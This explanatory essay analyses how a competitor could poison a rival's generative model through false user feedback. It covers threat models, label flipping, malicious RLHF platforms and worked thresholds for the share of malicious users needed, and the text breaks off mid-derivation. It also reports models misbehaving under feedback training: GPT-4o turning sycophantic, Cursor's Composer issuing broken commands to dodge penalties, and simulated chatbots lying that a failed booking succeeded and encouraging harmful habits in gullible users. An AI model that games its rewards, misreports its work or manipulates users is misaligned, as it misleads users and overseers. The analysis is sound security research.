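# Poisoning a rival's generative model through its user feedback

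## What does it mean to poison a rival's model through its users?

Data poisoning means corrupting a machine-learning model through its training data. Many generative models (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) are trained in part on people's judgements of their outputs, and some of those judgements come from ordinary users who rate an answer or pick one image out of four. A competitor could exploit this by directing people to use a rival's service and give misleading feedback about what users like, in the hope that the rival trains its next model on that feedback and ends up with a worse product.

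In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) develop this idea for two companies that serve people with similar tastes. The attacking platform collects outputs from the target platform and shows them to its own customers to learn what people prefer. It then sends malicious users to the target platform, where they deliberately give false feedback by selecting outputs that genuine users would pass over. They use only the actions available to any user. The target platform trains its next model on everyone's selections, including the malicious ones, and the cycle repeats with the new model. If the attack works, the target's outputs move steadily away from what its genuine users prefer. "Misalignment" here refers to that departure, a narrower sense than the word usually has in AI safety.

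Wei and Zhang mention ChatGPT and Claude, and Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, as examples of services that compete for the same users. They do not accuse any of the companies behind these services of an attack.

### How feedback turns into a new model

A feedback channel is any route by which users' ratings, choices or behaviour enter a model's training data. Developers can use ratings in several ways, and the effect a false rating can have depends on which one the developer chooses.

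Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, gets one short, clear answer and one long, rambling one, and clicks on the short one. The record of that click is a preference label. Wei and Zhang write it as a number: 0 if the user prefers the first output, 1 if the user prefers the second, and 0.5 for a tie. A choice among more outputs yields more labels, since a user who picks the second of three images prefers it to both the first and the third. A label flip reverses the label without changing the outputs. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, points out that a label only ranks the outputs shown. The label would be the same if both kettle answers were wrong.

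People are inconsistent, so one label is weak evidence. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, treats each choice as partly a matter of chance. Every output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, a number for how much users like it, and a user picks $x$ over $z$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(x)}}{e^{r(x)}+e^{r(z)}}.$$

If the short answer has a reward of 2 and the long one a reward of 1, a user picks the short one 73% of the time. This probability depends only on the gap between the rewards, so rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%. When a user picks one output from a larger set, the denominator sums over the whole set.

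Nobody observes $r(x)$ directly, so a separate model, called a reward model, estimates it from preference labels. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If 73 out of 100 people preferred the short kettle answer, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1. If someone then reverses 23 of those 73 labels, the count becomes 50 to 50, the best-fitting gap falls to zero, and the reward model scores the two answers equally, even though 73 people preferred the short one.

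Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually uses such a reward model. The generative model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty with weight $\beta$ keeps the generative model close to its original version. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each output by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If a model initially gives the short and the long answer equally often, and the short answer's reward is higher by 1, training raises the short answer's probability to 73% at $\beta = 1$ and to 88% at $\beta = 0.5$, where the penalty is weaker. An error in the reward model therefore carries over into the outputs.

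Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model and trains on pairs of outputs. It compares the model being trained, $\pi$, with a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and widens the gap

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{preferred})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{preferred})}-\log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})}.$$

Suppose the frozen copy gives each kettle answer a probability of 10%. If training leaves the short answer at 10% and cuts the long one to 5%, the gap has widened, which is progress by DPO's measure, even though the short answer is no more likely than before. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), models trained with DPO on poisoned pairs learned the poisoned preference, but it carried over only partly to the responses they wrote for new prompts. The paper gives this property of DPO as a possible reason.

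Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from votes on single answers and doesn't need pairs. A thumbs-up on the short kettle answer makes that answer more probable relative to the frozen copy, and a thumbs-down on the long one makes it less probable, whether or not the same user saw both. KTO suits live services well because, according to Lambert, a vote on a single response is one of the most common kinds of feedback that companies collect from everyday use.

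The last concept is the self-consuming loop, in which a developer repeatedly retrains a model on its own outputs. Users have often curated these outputs first, so that only the ones they selected become training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the image generator Midjourney. A user types a request, receives four images and asks for a larger version of one of them. Only the enlarged images went into JourneyDB, a dataset that others can train on. A model trained on such data learns to imitate the selected images. This training requires no reward model and doesn't use the rejected images.

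Small advantages compound in such a loop. If a model draws cats and dogs equally often and shows its pictures in pairs to users who prefer cats by a reward gap of 1, users pick the cat in 73% of the mixed pairs. Since half of all pairs are mixed and a quarter are cats only, cats make up 62% of the selected pictures. The model retrained on these pictures draws 62% cats, the next one 72%, and the one after that 82%. Ferbach and colleagues show that if users choose from very large sets, $t$ rounds of this have the same effect as RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. They also prove that, with honest curation and no other training data, the loop converges on the outputs that users like most. So a company that trains on its users' favourite images is in effect doing preference training, and anyone who can influence which images count as favourites can influence that training.

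### The attacker's goal, knowledge, powers and limits

Wei and Zhang's attacker wants the target's next model to have a lower expected reward than the present one, as judged by genuine users, and doesn't much care what the model produces instead. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, study an attacker with a narrower goal, which is to make the model show one chosen behaviour whenever a user raises the relevant subject. The behaviour might be stating a made-up fact, reporting fake financial news or writing insecure code. This attacker is a single user with no company behind them, but the aim would also suit a competitor, since a coding assistant with a reputation for insecure code will lose programmers.

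The broad goal assumes that genuine users have stable preferences for the model to depart from. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and lets people's tastes drift towards whatever the model shows them. If people do behave this way, a poisoned model might shift some of its users' tastes towards its own output, which would close part of the gap the attacker created. Nobody seems to have analysed this case for an attack.

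To cause general drift, the attacker needs the target's outputs, which it can get by using the service, and it needs to know which of them people like. It cannot look up $r(x)$, so it trains its own reward model on its own customers' choices. A competitor can do this more easily than a vandal because its business already records such choices. The method works only if the two groups of customers have similar preferences, and Wei and Zhang assume that these follow the same distribution. That seems a fair approximation for two general-purpose chatbots, but it would be a poor one for a service used by illustrators and another used by teenagers, and the attacker could spend money promoting outputs that the target's users like. Hillel and colleagues' attacker needs no preference data, because it knows from the start which falsehood it wants to plant.

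The attacker has only the access a customer has. In Wei and Zhang's version, a malicious user chooses among the outputs on the screen. In the version of Hillel and colleagues, the user also writes the prompt, then votes on the response. In both versions, the target's own model writes the response, and the attacker cannot edit the training data, change the training code or inspect the model's weights. False feedback can therefore only strengthen or weaken things the model already produces at least some of the time, so an attacker who wants to reinforce a particular falsehood has to get the model to produce it first.

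Wei and Zhang write $\phi$ for the share of users who are malicious. A selection follows the genuine users' rewards with probability $1-\phi$ and the malicious users' rewards with probability $\phi$. If 30% of users in the cats and dogs example are malicious, with tastes exactly opposite to everyone else's, cats win 59% of the mixed pairs instead of 73%, and the next model draws 55% cats instead of 62%. The model still moves toward what genuine users want, but more slowly. That delay is somewhat useful to a competitor, but it falls short of Wei and Zhang's stated goal of lowering the expected reward.

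In a "label flip," the attacking platform reverses labels in its own copy of the preference data, without breaking into the target's records. The altered copy then guides what the malicious users select on the rival's service. Choosing which labels to reverse is an optimization problem with several published solutions.

An attacker can falsify only as many choices as money and staff allow, and some of that effort is wasted because some malicious users will fail to place their assigned choices and the target may leave others out of its training data. Wei and Zhang represent these limits by assuming that the attacker can flip at most $\kappa n$ of $n$ labels, where $\kappa$ is the success rate of the falsification. They concede that a real attacker may not know this rate, although their experiments treat it as given. The rate $\kappa$ differs from $\phi$ because it is a share of the labels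 in the attacker's working dataset, while $\phi$ is a share of the people on the target platform, so "20%" can describe two quite different attacks.

The attack is most limited when user feedback never reaches training. Lambert notes that some applications use people's preferences only to compare models. Malicious users there could at most distort the comparison, perhaps leading the company to release the worse of two models. The risk of detection also limits the attacker. Selections that differ wildly from everyone else's stand out, so Wei and Zhang's attacker accepts a weaker attack to keep the falsified reward model close to the genuine one.

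This threat model also leaves out a risk to the attacker. It treats the target as an isolated model that learns from its own outputs and perhaps some real data, but in practice models also train on one another's outputs, which circulate on the web. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models coupled in this way. It finds that curation of one can change how well the other fits its own users, and that the coupling can weaken or even reverse the benefit of honest curation. The paper is not about attacks, but a company that poisons a rival and then trains on web data full of the rival's outputs might partly poison its own model.

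### Other attacks, and what the attacker can touch

Planting web pages is an attack on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from material that its developer gathers largely from the web. The attacker publishes pages, or alters existing ones, and waits for the developer to collect them. The attacker writes all of the planted text that the model may learn from, needs no account with the developer, and leaves no trace in the developer's feedback logs. Wei and Zhang cite earlier research that found this attack cheap enough to be a practical threat.

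Prompt injection involves no training. The attacker hides instructions in a document, an email or a web page, and an already trained model follows them when it reads the text during a task. The behaviour stops once the text is gone. False feedback, by contrast, changes nothing during the malicious user's own session. Any effect appears in a later model and reaches everybody who uses it.

False feedback is most easily confused with an attack in which someone with access to the dataset inserts finished examples. In the threat model of *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), an attacker adds a small set of instructions, each with a complete response, to the data on which a developer fine-tunes a model (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset). This attacker cannot change the original weights, the training algorithm or the order of the data, but has the large advantage of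 writing the responses, and so can insert a sentence that the model would never have produced. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* considers a case in which the developer itself adopts the poisoned data, so the attacker does not even need to break in.

Hillel and colleagues observe that earlier studies of poisoned preference data typically assume an attacker who controls both the question and the response. In their own experiments, they use direct insertion only as an upper bound on what an ordinary user might achieve. A high success rate in a study that gives the attacker this much control is therefore poor evidence of what a rival's paid raters could do.

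### Slow drift and outright failure

Wei and Zhang write that traditional poisoning attacks often try to make a model fail outright. Such a failure is usually easy to notice. If a new image model produces noise, its developer sees this in the first tests, goes back to the previous version and searches the data added since. Gradual misalignment is harder to notice. Each model suits users' taste slightly less than it would have without the attack, and a comparison with its immediate predecessor shows at most a small change, which could have many causes.

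Wei and Zhang argue, with some good reasons, that this makes their attack "difficult to trace". The attacker injects no foreign text or images, since each falsified selection is a permitted choice of something the target's own model made. Tastes differ, so one strange choice proves nothing about the person who made it, and a company that discards all unusual choices will also discard the honest preferences of minorities among its users. The usual quality check may not help either, because in Wei and Zhang's image experiments picture quality did not drop noticeably, even as the model drew more and more of what users didn't want.

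But the main experiments measure rewards and the mix of images, and do not include a platform trying to find the culprit. By the end, the model under the strongest attack shown drew mostly the kinds of image that users liked least, and a company that showed a sample to a fresh group of paid raters would surely notice. Finding the cause would be harder. New models differ from old ones in their data, their training settings and much else, and a company whose users like its latest release less has to rule out its own mistakes before suspecting a competitor. For that reason I would trust the claim that the attack is hard to trace, but not a claim that the damage itself would stay hidden.

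## Do deployed models learn from their users' feedback?

OpenAI, Meta and the developer of the code editor Cursor have each described training a model on what ordinary users did with it. None of these accounts quite matches the case Wei and Zhang analyse, in which the target platform retrains its model to imitate the outputs that users picked. The companies mostly turn feedback into one reward among several. Outsiders can reach some of their feedback channels much more easily than others.

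### Votes and reactions

A thumbs-up button is the easiest channel to reach, since a false vote takes one click. ChatGPT is the best-known product whose developer has trained on users' votes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later.

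OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes to teach its models, and that in its April update to GPT‑4o it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), it said that it trains its models with several reward signals at once and that the update added one built from users' votes. OpenAI believed that this signal, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because these changes were combined, the episode doesn't show how much harm the votes did on their own, but they did go directly into training at a company that then had 500 million weekly users.

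Votes could also affect whether OpenAI released a model. Before a release, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives a small group of users the new model and compares their votes, side-by-side choices and usage with everyone else's. The results for the April update looked good, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The good results came from ordinary users who liked being agreed with, not from an attacker. Afterwards OpenAI promised to take its testers' impressions more seriously, and planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for users who want to comment on a model before launch. Malicious users might find it easier to volunteer for this phase than to get into a test group that OpenAI picks.

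Meta has published far more detail. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, or "Love reaction", that people can attach to a response from the Meta AI chatbot. They preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would stay. When the share of a user's first-day responses with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up, the same difference was associated with 5% higher odds.

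Users give about one heart per thousand messages. The team assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get one. Responses without a heart counted as negative examples. An account that gave a heart to every response would produce positive labels at roughly a thousand times the normal rate, if nothing capped it. Because hearts are so rare, a small share of users could supply a much larger share of the labels.

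Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The other rewards, for helpfulness and safety, came from models trained on annotators' judgements and had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
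|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 responses. The last column is more relevant to poisoning. People often give a heart to the message that ends a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training then made the model say goodbye more often, and the version with the highest weight kept saying it to people who had typed gibberish. Malicious users could try to create a similar correlation on purpose, but it would have to stand out among 100,000 hearts, and the helpfulness and safety rewards would counteract it if the favoured responses were bad.

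Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial". They also found that their reward model gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give hearts to a chatbot that refuses their requests. Filtering out such examples helped only marginally, so Meta left the data largely unfiltered, including the adversarial examples, and relied on the safety reward to compensate. The team also recommends using the heart predictor as one check on new models before release, because its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that ten earlier models received in live tests. If malicious hearts corrupted the predictor, they would distort this check as well as the training.

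### Choices and everyday behaviour

The feedback closest to Wei and Zhang's model is a choice among several outputs, and there is little public evidence on whether deployed models learn from such choices. OpenAI lists side-by-side choices among the measurements in its A/B tests, but not among its training rewards. For images, the JourneyDB dataset mentioned earlier shows that Midjourney users' selections can reach outside developers, but not whether Midjourney trains its own models on them.

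Cursor learns from behaviour instead. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key or rejects by carrying on. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If users accept a certain kind of suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

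$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

A threshold like this can magnify false feedback. Suppose genuine users accept a useful type of suggestion 30% of the time. If a fifth of the people who see it always reject it on purpose, acceptance falls to 24%, the average reward turns negative, and training pushes the model to stop offering it to anyone. Cursor's real reward is more complicated, and a fifth of all users would be a lot of people, since Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. But for a suggestion that appears only in an obscure programming language, a fifth might not be many people.

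Cursor also updated Tab very quickly, needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Jain calls the approach unusual and writes that most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. OpenAI's pace was similar to theirs, with five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

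*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) from users' sessions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests it for serious regressions before release. It can repeat this as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, users of the updated model sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and left 2.3% more of the model's edits in place.

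Composer also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. Cursor originally threw out examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so Composer began issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. That is a good argument as long as the users are honest. Malicious users would reward the behaviour that everyone else objects to, and the company would have to distinguish their feedback from honest feedback.

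Fast retraining both helps and hinders an attacker. False feedback could affect the product within hours, and the attacker could quickly see whether it worked. But the company could also notice and correct the damage within hours, and because each round uses fresh data from the current model, later honest feedback would counteract earlier false feedback. If the model changes only every few months, the attacker has to wait much longer for a result, but it might also be much more lasting.

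### Annotators, public datasets and tuning platforms

Feedback from hired annotators, who supplied the helpfulness and safety judgements in Meta's system, is harder for an outsider to poison. A competitor would have to get its own people hired and have them give wrong answers despite written guidelines. Anyone can download a public preference dataset such as Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons between chatbot responses, but downloading it doesn't let them change the original. An outsider could publish a poisoned dataset and hope that a developer adopts it, but that is closer to inserting examples directly than to giving false feedback on a live service.

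In a related case, the attacker runs the training. Companies that lack the expertise to do RLHF can send their preference data to a platform or use ready-made software. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, suppose that the platform is malicious. It uses a classifier to find the customer's comparisons on a chosen topic and flips their preference labels before training the reward model. It leaves data on other topics untouched, so the platform looks normal to most customers.

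In their experiment, the customer supplies 6,192 comparisons to get a model that avoids hate speech, and a quarter of the comparisons contain hate speech. When the platform flipped all the labels in that quarter, one small reward model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1%, and another's fell from 66.7% to 63.4%. Entezami and Naseh then used such reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, an old language model. They report a clear shift in the outputs even when the platform flipped only a quarter of the relevant labels, or about 6% of the whole dataset.

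These results are weak evidence about modern systems. All the models had under a billion parameters, and the final outputs were scored by an unpoisoned reward model that matched human preferences only about two-thirds of the time. The attacker also has far more power than a malicious user, because it can read the customer's entire dataset and choose which labels to reverse. A competitor could use this method only if the target outsourced its training to the competitor or relied on software that the competitor had tampered with.

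### What the channel does without an attacker

Feedback can make a model behave worse even when nobody intends it to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (November 2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained chatbots with KTO on approval from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, users described a harmful habit and approved of responses that encouraged it. The model almost always behaved well at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging the habit.

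Williams and colleagues then made the second setting more realistic by letting only 2% of users reward bad advice. The training data included a short description of each person, and the descriptions of the 2% hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in those people while still giving everyone else sensible advice. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

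For poisoning, this means that honest users may not outvote a small minority, because a model that can tell which group it is talking to can learn from each group separately. Williams and colleagues list deliberate poisoning among the possible sources of such feedback. But the separation could also frustrate a competitor, whose aim is to spoil the service for genuine users. If malicious users differ recognisably from genuine ones, the model may behave badly only towards the malicious users.

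The obvious remedies did not work well. Mixing in safety data barely helped, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another model worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chatbot then talked people out of travelling instead of lying about the ticket. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target the 2%.

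These experiments used simulated users and fairly small models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues acknowledge the lack of real users, and cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF made models better at misleading real human evaluators. OpenAI, Meta and Cursor have since found in live products that training on user feedback can reward flattery, premature goodbyes and evasion, which are milder faults than the ones in the simulations. None of the three companies reported a model that singled out a vulnerable minority, but Meta found the largest increases in hearts in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where such targeting would be most worrying.

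### What the companies don't disclose

The size of the threat depends heavily on how much user feedback counts in training, how the company filters it, and how long it waits before using it. OpenAI's two accounts give none of these details. Meta's paper gives the weights and describes the filtering, but for an experiment, which may not match the company's everyday practice. Cursor discloses the delay but not the exact reward, and neither of its posts describes any check on who is giving the feedback.

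Entezami and Naseh cite 2024 help pages from OpenAI and Anthropic in connection with companies that collect user data for RLHF, but data-use terms that permit training on a conversation don't prove that a particular vote ever reached a reward model. Outside researchers can't easily find out by experiment either. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have proprietary safeguards they cannot evaluate. A competitor would be equally unsure whether its false votes had counted.

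## When does corrupted feedback pull a model away from what users want?

In the earlier example of cats and dogs, malicious users slowed the model's progress towards what genuine users like but did not reverse it. Most of the theory about when an attack can do more than slow progress comes from two papers. Ferbach and colleagues analysed a self-consuming loop in which every user is honest, and Wei and Zhang added malicious users.

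### Honest users

In each round, every user picks one of $K$ outputs, following the Bradley-Terry model, and the next model imitates the picks. Let $p_t(x)$ be the probability that the model of round $t$ produces output $x$. Then

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,H_t(x),$$

where $H_t(x)$ is the output's share of the picks divided by its share of everything users saw. An output with $H_t(x)=2$ becomes twice as common. This factor can never exceed $K$. If users see four images at a time and pick a certain rare image whenever it appears, it becomes at most four times as common in the next model. Ferbach and colleagues point out that a small $K$ therefore acts as a brake.

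It helps to call $e^{r(x)}$ the weight of an output, since users choose in proportion to it. When $K$ is very large, the factor becomes

$$H_t(x)=\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over the current model's outputs. Outputs with more than the average weight become more common, and the rest become rarer. The average itself then rises, and Ferbach and colleagues prove a minimum for the gain at any $K$:

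$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}.$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward of any output the original model can produce, and the variance measures how much the current outputs differ in their appeal to users. When they differ greatly, the model improves quickly because users have something to choose between. The average cannot rise above $e^{r_*}$, so the gains must eventually shrink to zero, and the variance must too. This is why the honest loop converges on users' favourites.

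Retraining a model on the outputs users prefer raises the average reward but reduces variety. Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Each round, their model generated 50,000 images, and simulated users who liked aeroplanes selected 2,500 of them for retraining. Over ten rounds, the model collapsed towards aeroplanes. In another run, the reward was an image classifier's confidence in its own answer, whatever the answer was. The mix of classes still became increasingly uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A platform therefore can't conclude that it is under attack just because its model is drifting towards a few kinds of output.

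### Adding malicious users

As before, $\phi$ is the share of users who are malicious. They choose according to their own reward, $\tilde r(x)$. Retraining reproduces the distribution of the picks, so the factor for each output is the average of the factors that the two groups would produce alone, weighted by the groups' shares. With very many candidates, this gives Wei and Zhang's Lemma 3.1:

$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\left[(1-\phi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]}+\phi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{\tilde r}]}\right].$$

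To find out whether genuine users are better off, multiply both sides by $e^{r(x)}$ and add up over all outputs. The average of a squared quantity equals its variance plus the square of its average, and the average of a product equals the covariance plus the product of the averages. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]=\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]+(1-\phi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]}+\phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_t(e^{r},e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{\tilde r}]}.$$

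The variance term is the improvement from genuine users, reduced because they are now only a share $1-\phi$ of the whole, and it is never negative. The covariance term is positive if malicious users tend to favour outputs that genuine users also favour, and negative if they tend to favour outputs that genuine users dislike.

Wei and Zhang extend this to any number of candidates in Lemma 3.3, which bounds the new average from above and below using the same variance and covariance. The signs of the terms are more reliable than the sizes of the bounds, because the proof divides by the same constant whether the covariance is positive or negative.

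If the covariance is positive in every round, the reward keeps rising and the attack helps the target. If it is zero, the model still converges on what genuine users like best, but more slowly. People who click at random have this effect because their choices are unrelated to quality. Only a negative covariance can work against genuine users, and convergence is then no longer guaranteed.

### An example with two kinds of output

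The numbers in this example are illustrative arithmetic based on Lemma 3.1, and don't come from Wei and Zhang's paper. A model produces two types of output, A and B, in equal amounts. Genuine users weight them 3 to 1, so they pick A three times out of four when they see one of each. Malicious users have the opposite taste and weight them 1 to 3. If A's current share is $a$, and users choose from very many candidates, the next share is

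$$a'=a\left[(1-\phi)\frac{3}{1+2a}+\phi\,\frac{1}{3-2a}\right].$$

With 20% malicious users, A's share rises from 50% to 65%, then to 75.5%, and eventually approaches 100%. The attack slows the target's model but doesn't change where it ends up. With 30% malicious users, A's share settles at 90%, and with 40% it settles at 70%. In these two cases the model ends up worse than it would with honest feedback, but still better for genuine users than it was at the start. The attacker needs more than half of all users to push A's share below its original 50%.

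The first threshold is at $\phi=0.25$, where the attack begins to have a permanent effect. When B has almost disappeared, genuine users pick it only a third as often as its share of the candidates would suggest, and malicious users pick it three times as often. B's share then changes each round by a factor of

$$\frac{1-\phi}{3}+3\phi,$$

which equals 1 when $\phi$ is a quarter. Below that, B dies out. Above it, B recovers whenever it gets rare. If genuine users prefer A by a ratio of $\rho$ to 1 and malicious users prefer B by the same ratio, the threshold is $1/(\rho+1)$. It is 40% for a mild preference of 1.5 to 1 and only 10% for a strong one of 9 to 1. That may seem backwards, since one might expect strong preferences to protect genuine users. But in this calculation the malicious users' preferences get stronger as well, and with a huge choice of candidates they can always find the rare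 output they want.

The number of candidates therefore matters a great deal. Suppose users see only two outputs at a time and A's share has reached 90%. Then 81% of the pairs contain only A, and malicious users can do no harm by choosing between them. In a mixed pair, A wins with probability $0.75(1-\phi)+0.25\phi$, which stays above one half as long as fewer than half of all users are malicious, so attackers now need half of the users instead of a quarter.

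Malicious users can also attack less subtly by picking B every time they see it. With two candidates, A then wins a mixed pair with probability $0.75(1-\phi)$, and the threshold falls from a half to a third. The table gives the share of malicious users above which A no longer takes over completely. The same calculation gives the row for four candidates, the number Midjourney displays.

| Candidates shown | Malicious users weight A and B 1 to 3 | Malicious users always pick B |
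|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 17% |
| Very many | 25% | any share above zero |

With two candidates, B takes over completely once the share of attackers crosses the threshold. With more candidates, the model settles on a mixture. For example, if 20% of users always pick B from a very large set, A's share settles at 70%. A small group can therefore do some damage to a service that offers users many candidates, but a large enough group can more easily take over a service that offers only two.

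The effect of an attack also depends on the model's starting point. With a 30% share of malicious users, a model that had already reached 99% A would decline towards 90%, while one that started at 50% would still improve. The decline would be slow, since with very many candidates B's share would rise from 1% to only about 1.1% in the first round.

### Why a negative covariance is not enough

In this example, the two weights of any output add up to 4, so the covariance is always exactly the negative of the variance. It is negative when 20% of users are malicious and the model converges on A anyway. It is also negative when 60% are malicious and A falls to 30%. The sign alone therefore cannot distinguish a failed attack from a successful one. For the reward to fall, the covariance term has to outweigh the variance term:

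$$\phi\,\frac{|\mathrm{Cov}_t(e^{r},e^{\tilde r})|}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{\tilde r}]}>(1-\phi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}]}.$$

At the start, the average weight is 2 for both groups, so the model moves toward the larger group's preference. As A becomes more common, the average rises for genuine users and falls for malicious ones, which makes each malicious pick more influential. At 90% A the averages are 2.8 and 1.2, and with 30% malicious users each term equals 0.09, so the two cancel and the model stops changing.

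Wei and Zhang's attack algorithms try to make the covariance as negative as possible. This is sensible, but under the assumptions of their lemmas it doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed.

Their experiments succeed partly because a single reward model, trained on a preference dataset with some of its labels flipped (usually 20%), selects all 25,000 images for the next round of training. They don't simulate a crowd in which a share $\phi$ is malicious. In terms of the lemmas, this setup is like setting $\phi$ to 1 and letting $\tilde r$ be a distorted version of genuine taste. The variance term then vanishes, and with very many candidates a negative covariance is enough to lower the reward. So the experiments measure the harm that follows if false labels corrupt a reward model that makes every selection, not the harm that the same percentage of users could do.

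Some companies may be closer to this setup than to the crowd, because a developer that trains a reward model on everyone's feedback also ends up with one set of scores for everything. In the two-type example, if 20% of users had opposite tastes, A would win 65% of comparisons with B instead of 75%. The fitted reward gap would shrink from $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, to about 0.6, but it would still favour A. The gap would reverse only if more than half the users were malicious, or more than a third if the malicious users always chose B, the same thresholds as in the loop with two candidates. With millions of possible outputs, an attacker might do much better by choosing carefully which comparisons to falsify.

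### Does adding real data protect the model?

Companies rarely train only on their own model's outputs. Earlier research, which both papers cite, found that mixing in real data, such as photographs or text written by people, helps keep a self-consuming loop stable. One might hope that real data also protects against malicious users.

Suppose a model is trained on $\lambda$ parts of selected outputs for every part of real data. Ferbach and colleagues show that when all users are honest, they come to like the model's outputs more than the real data, but the model doesn't end up producing only their favourites. In their CIFAR-10 test with $\lambda=1/2$, where two-thirds of the training data were real, the model kept producing the ten classes in roughly equal proportions while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

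They also prove a limit on how far the model can move. If $\lambda<1/(K-1)$, no output can become more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda(K-1)}$$

times as common as it is in the reference data. With four candidates and one-sixth of the training data coming from users' selections ($\lambda=0.2$), the limit is 2.5 times. Ferbach and colleagues don't consider attackers, but their proof relies only on the fact that one round of selection can multiply an output's share by at most $K$, which holds for malicious selections as well. The limit therefore applies to an attack too. An attacker facing such a platform could make a bad kind of image two and a half times as common at most, however many users it controlled. The condition is demanding, because fewer than one in $K$ training examples may come from users' selections.

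Wei and Zhang's Lemma 3.4 approaches the question from the genuine users' side. It assumes that the share of malicious users stays constant and that the loop starts from a model that matches the real data. For every round after the first,

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}]\ge\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[e^{r}]+\phi(1+\lambda)\left(1-\Big(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\Big)^{t}\right)\mathrm{Cov}_{\min},$$

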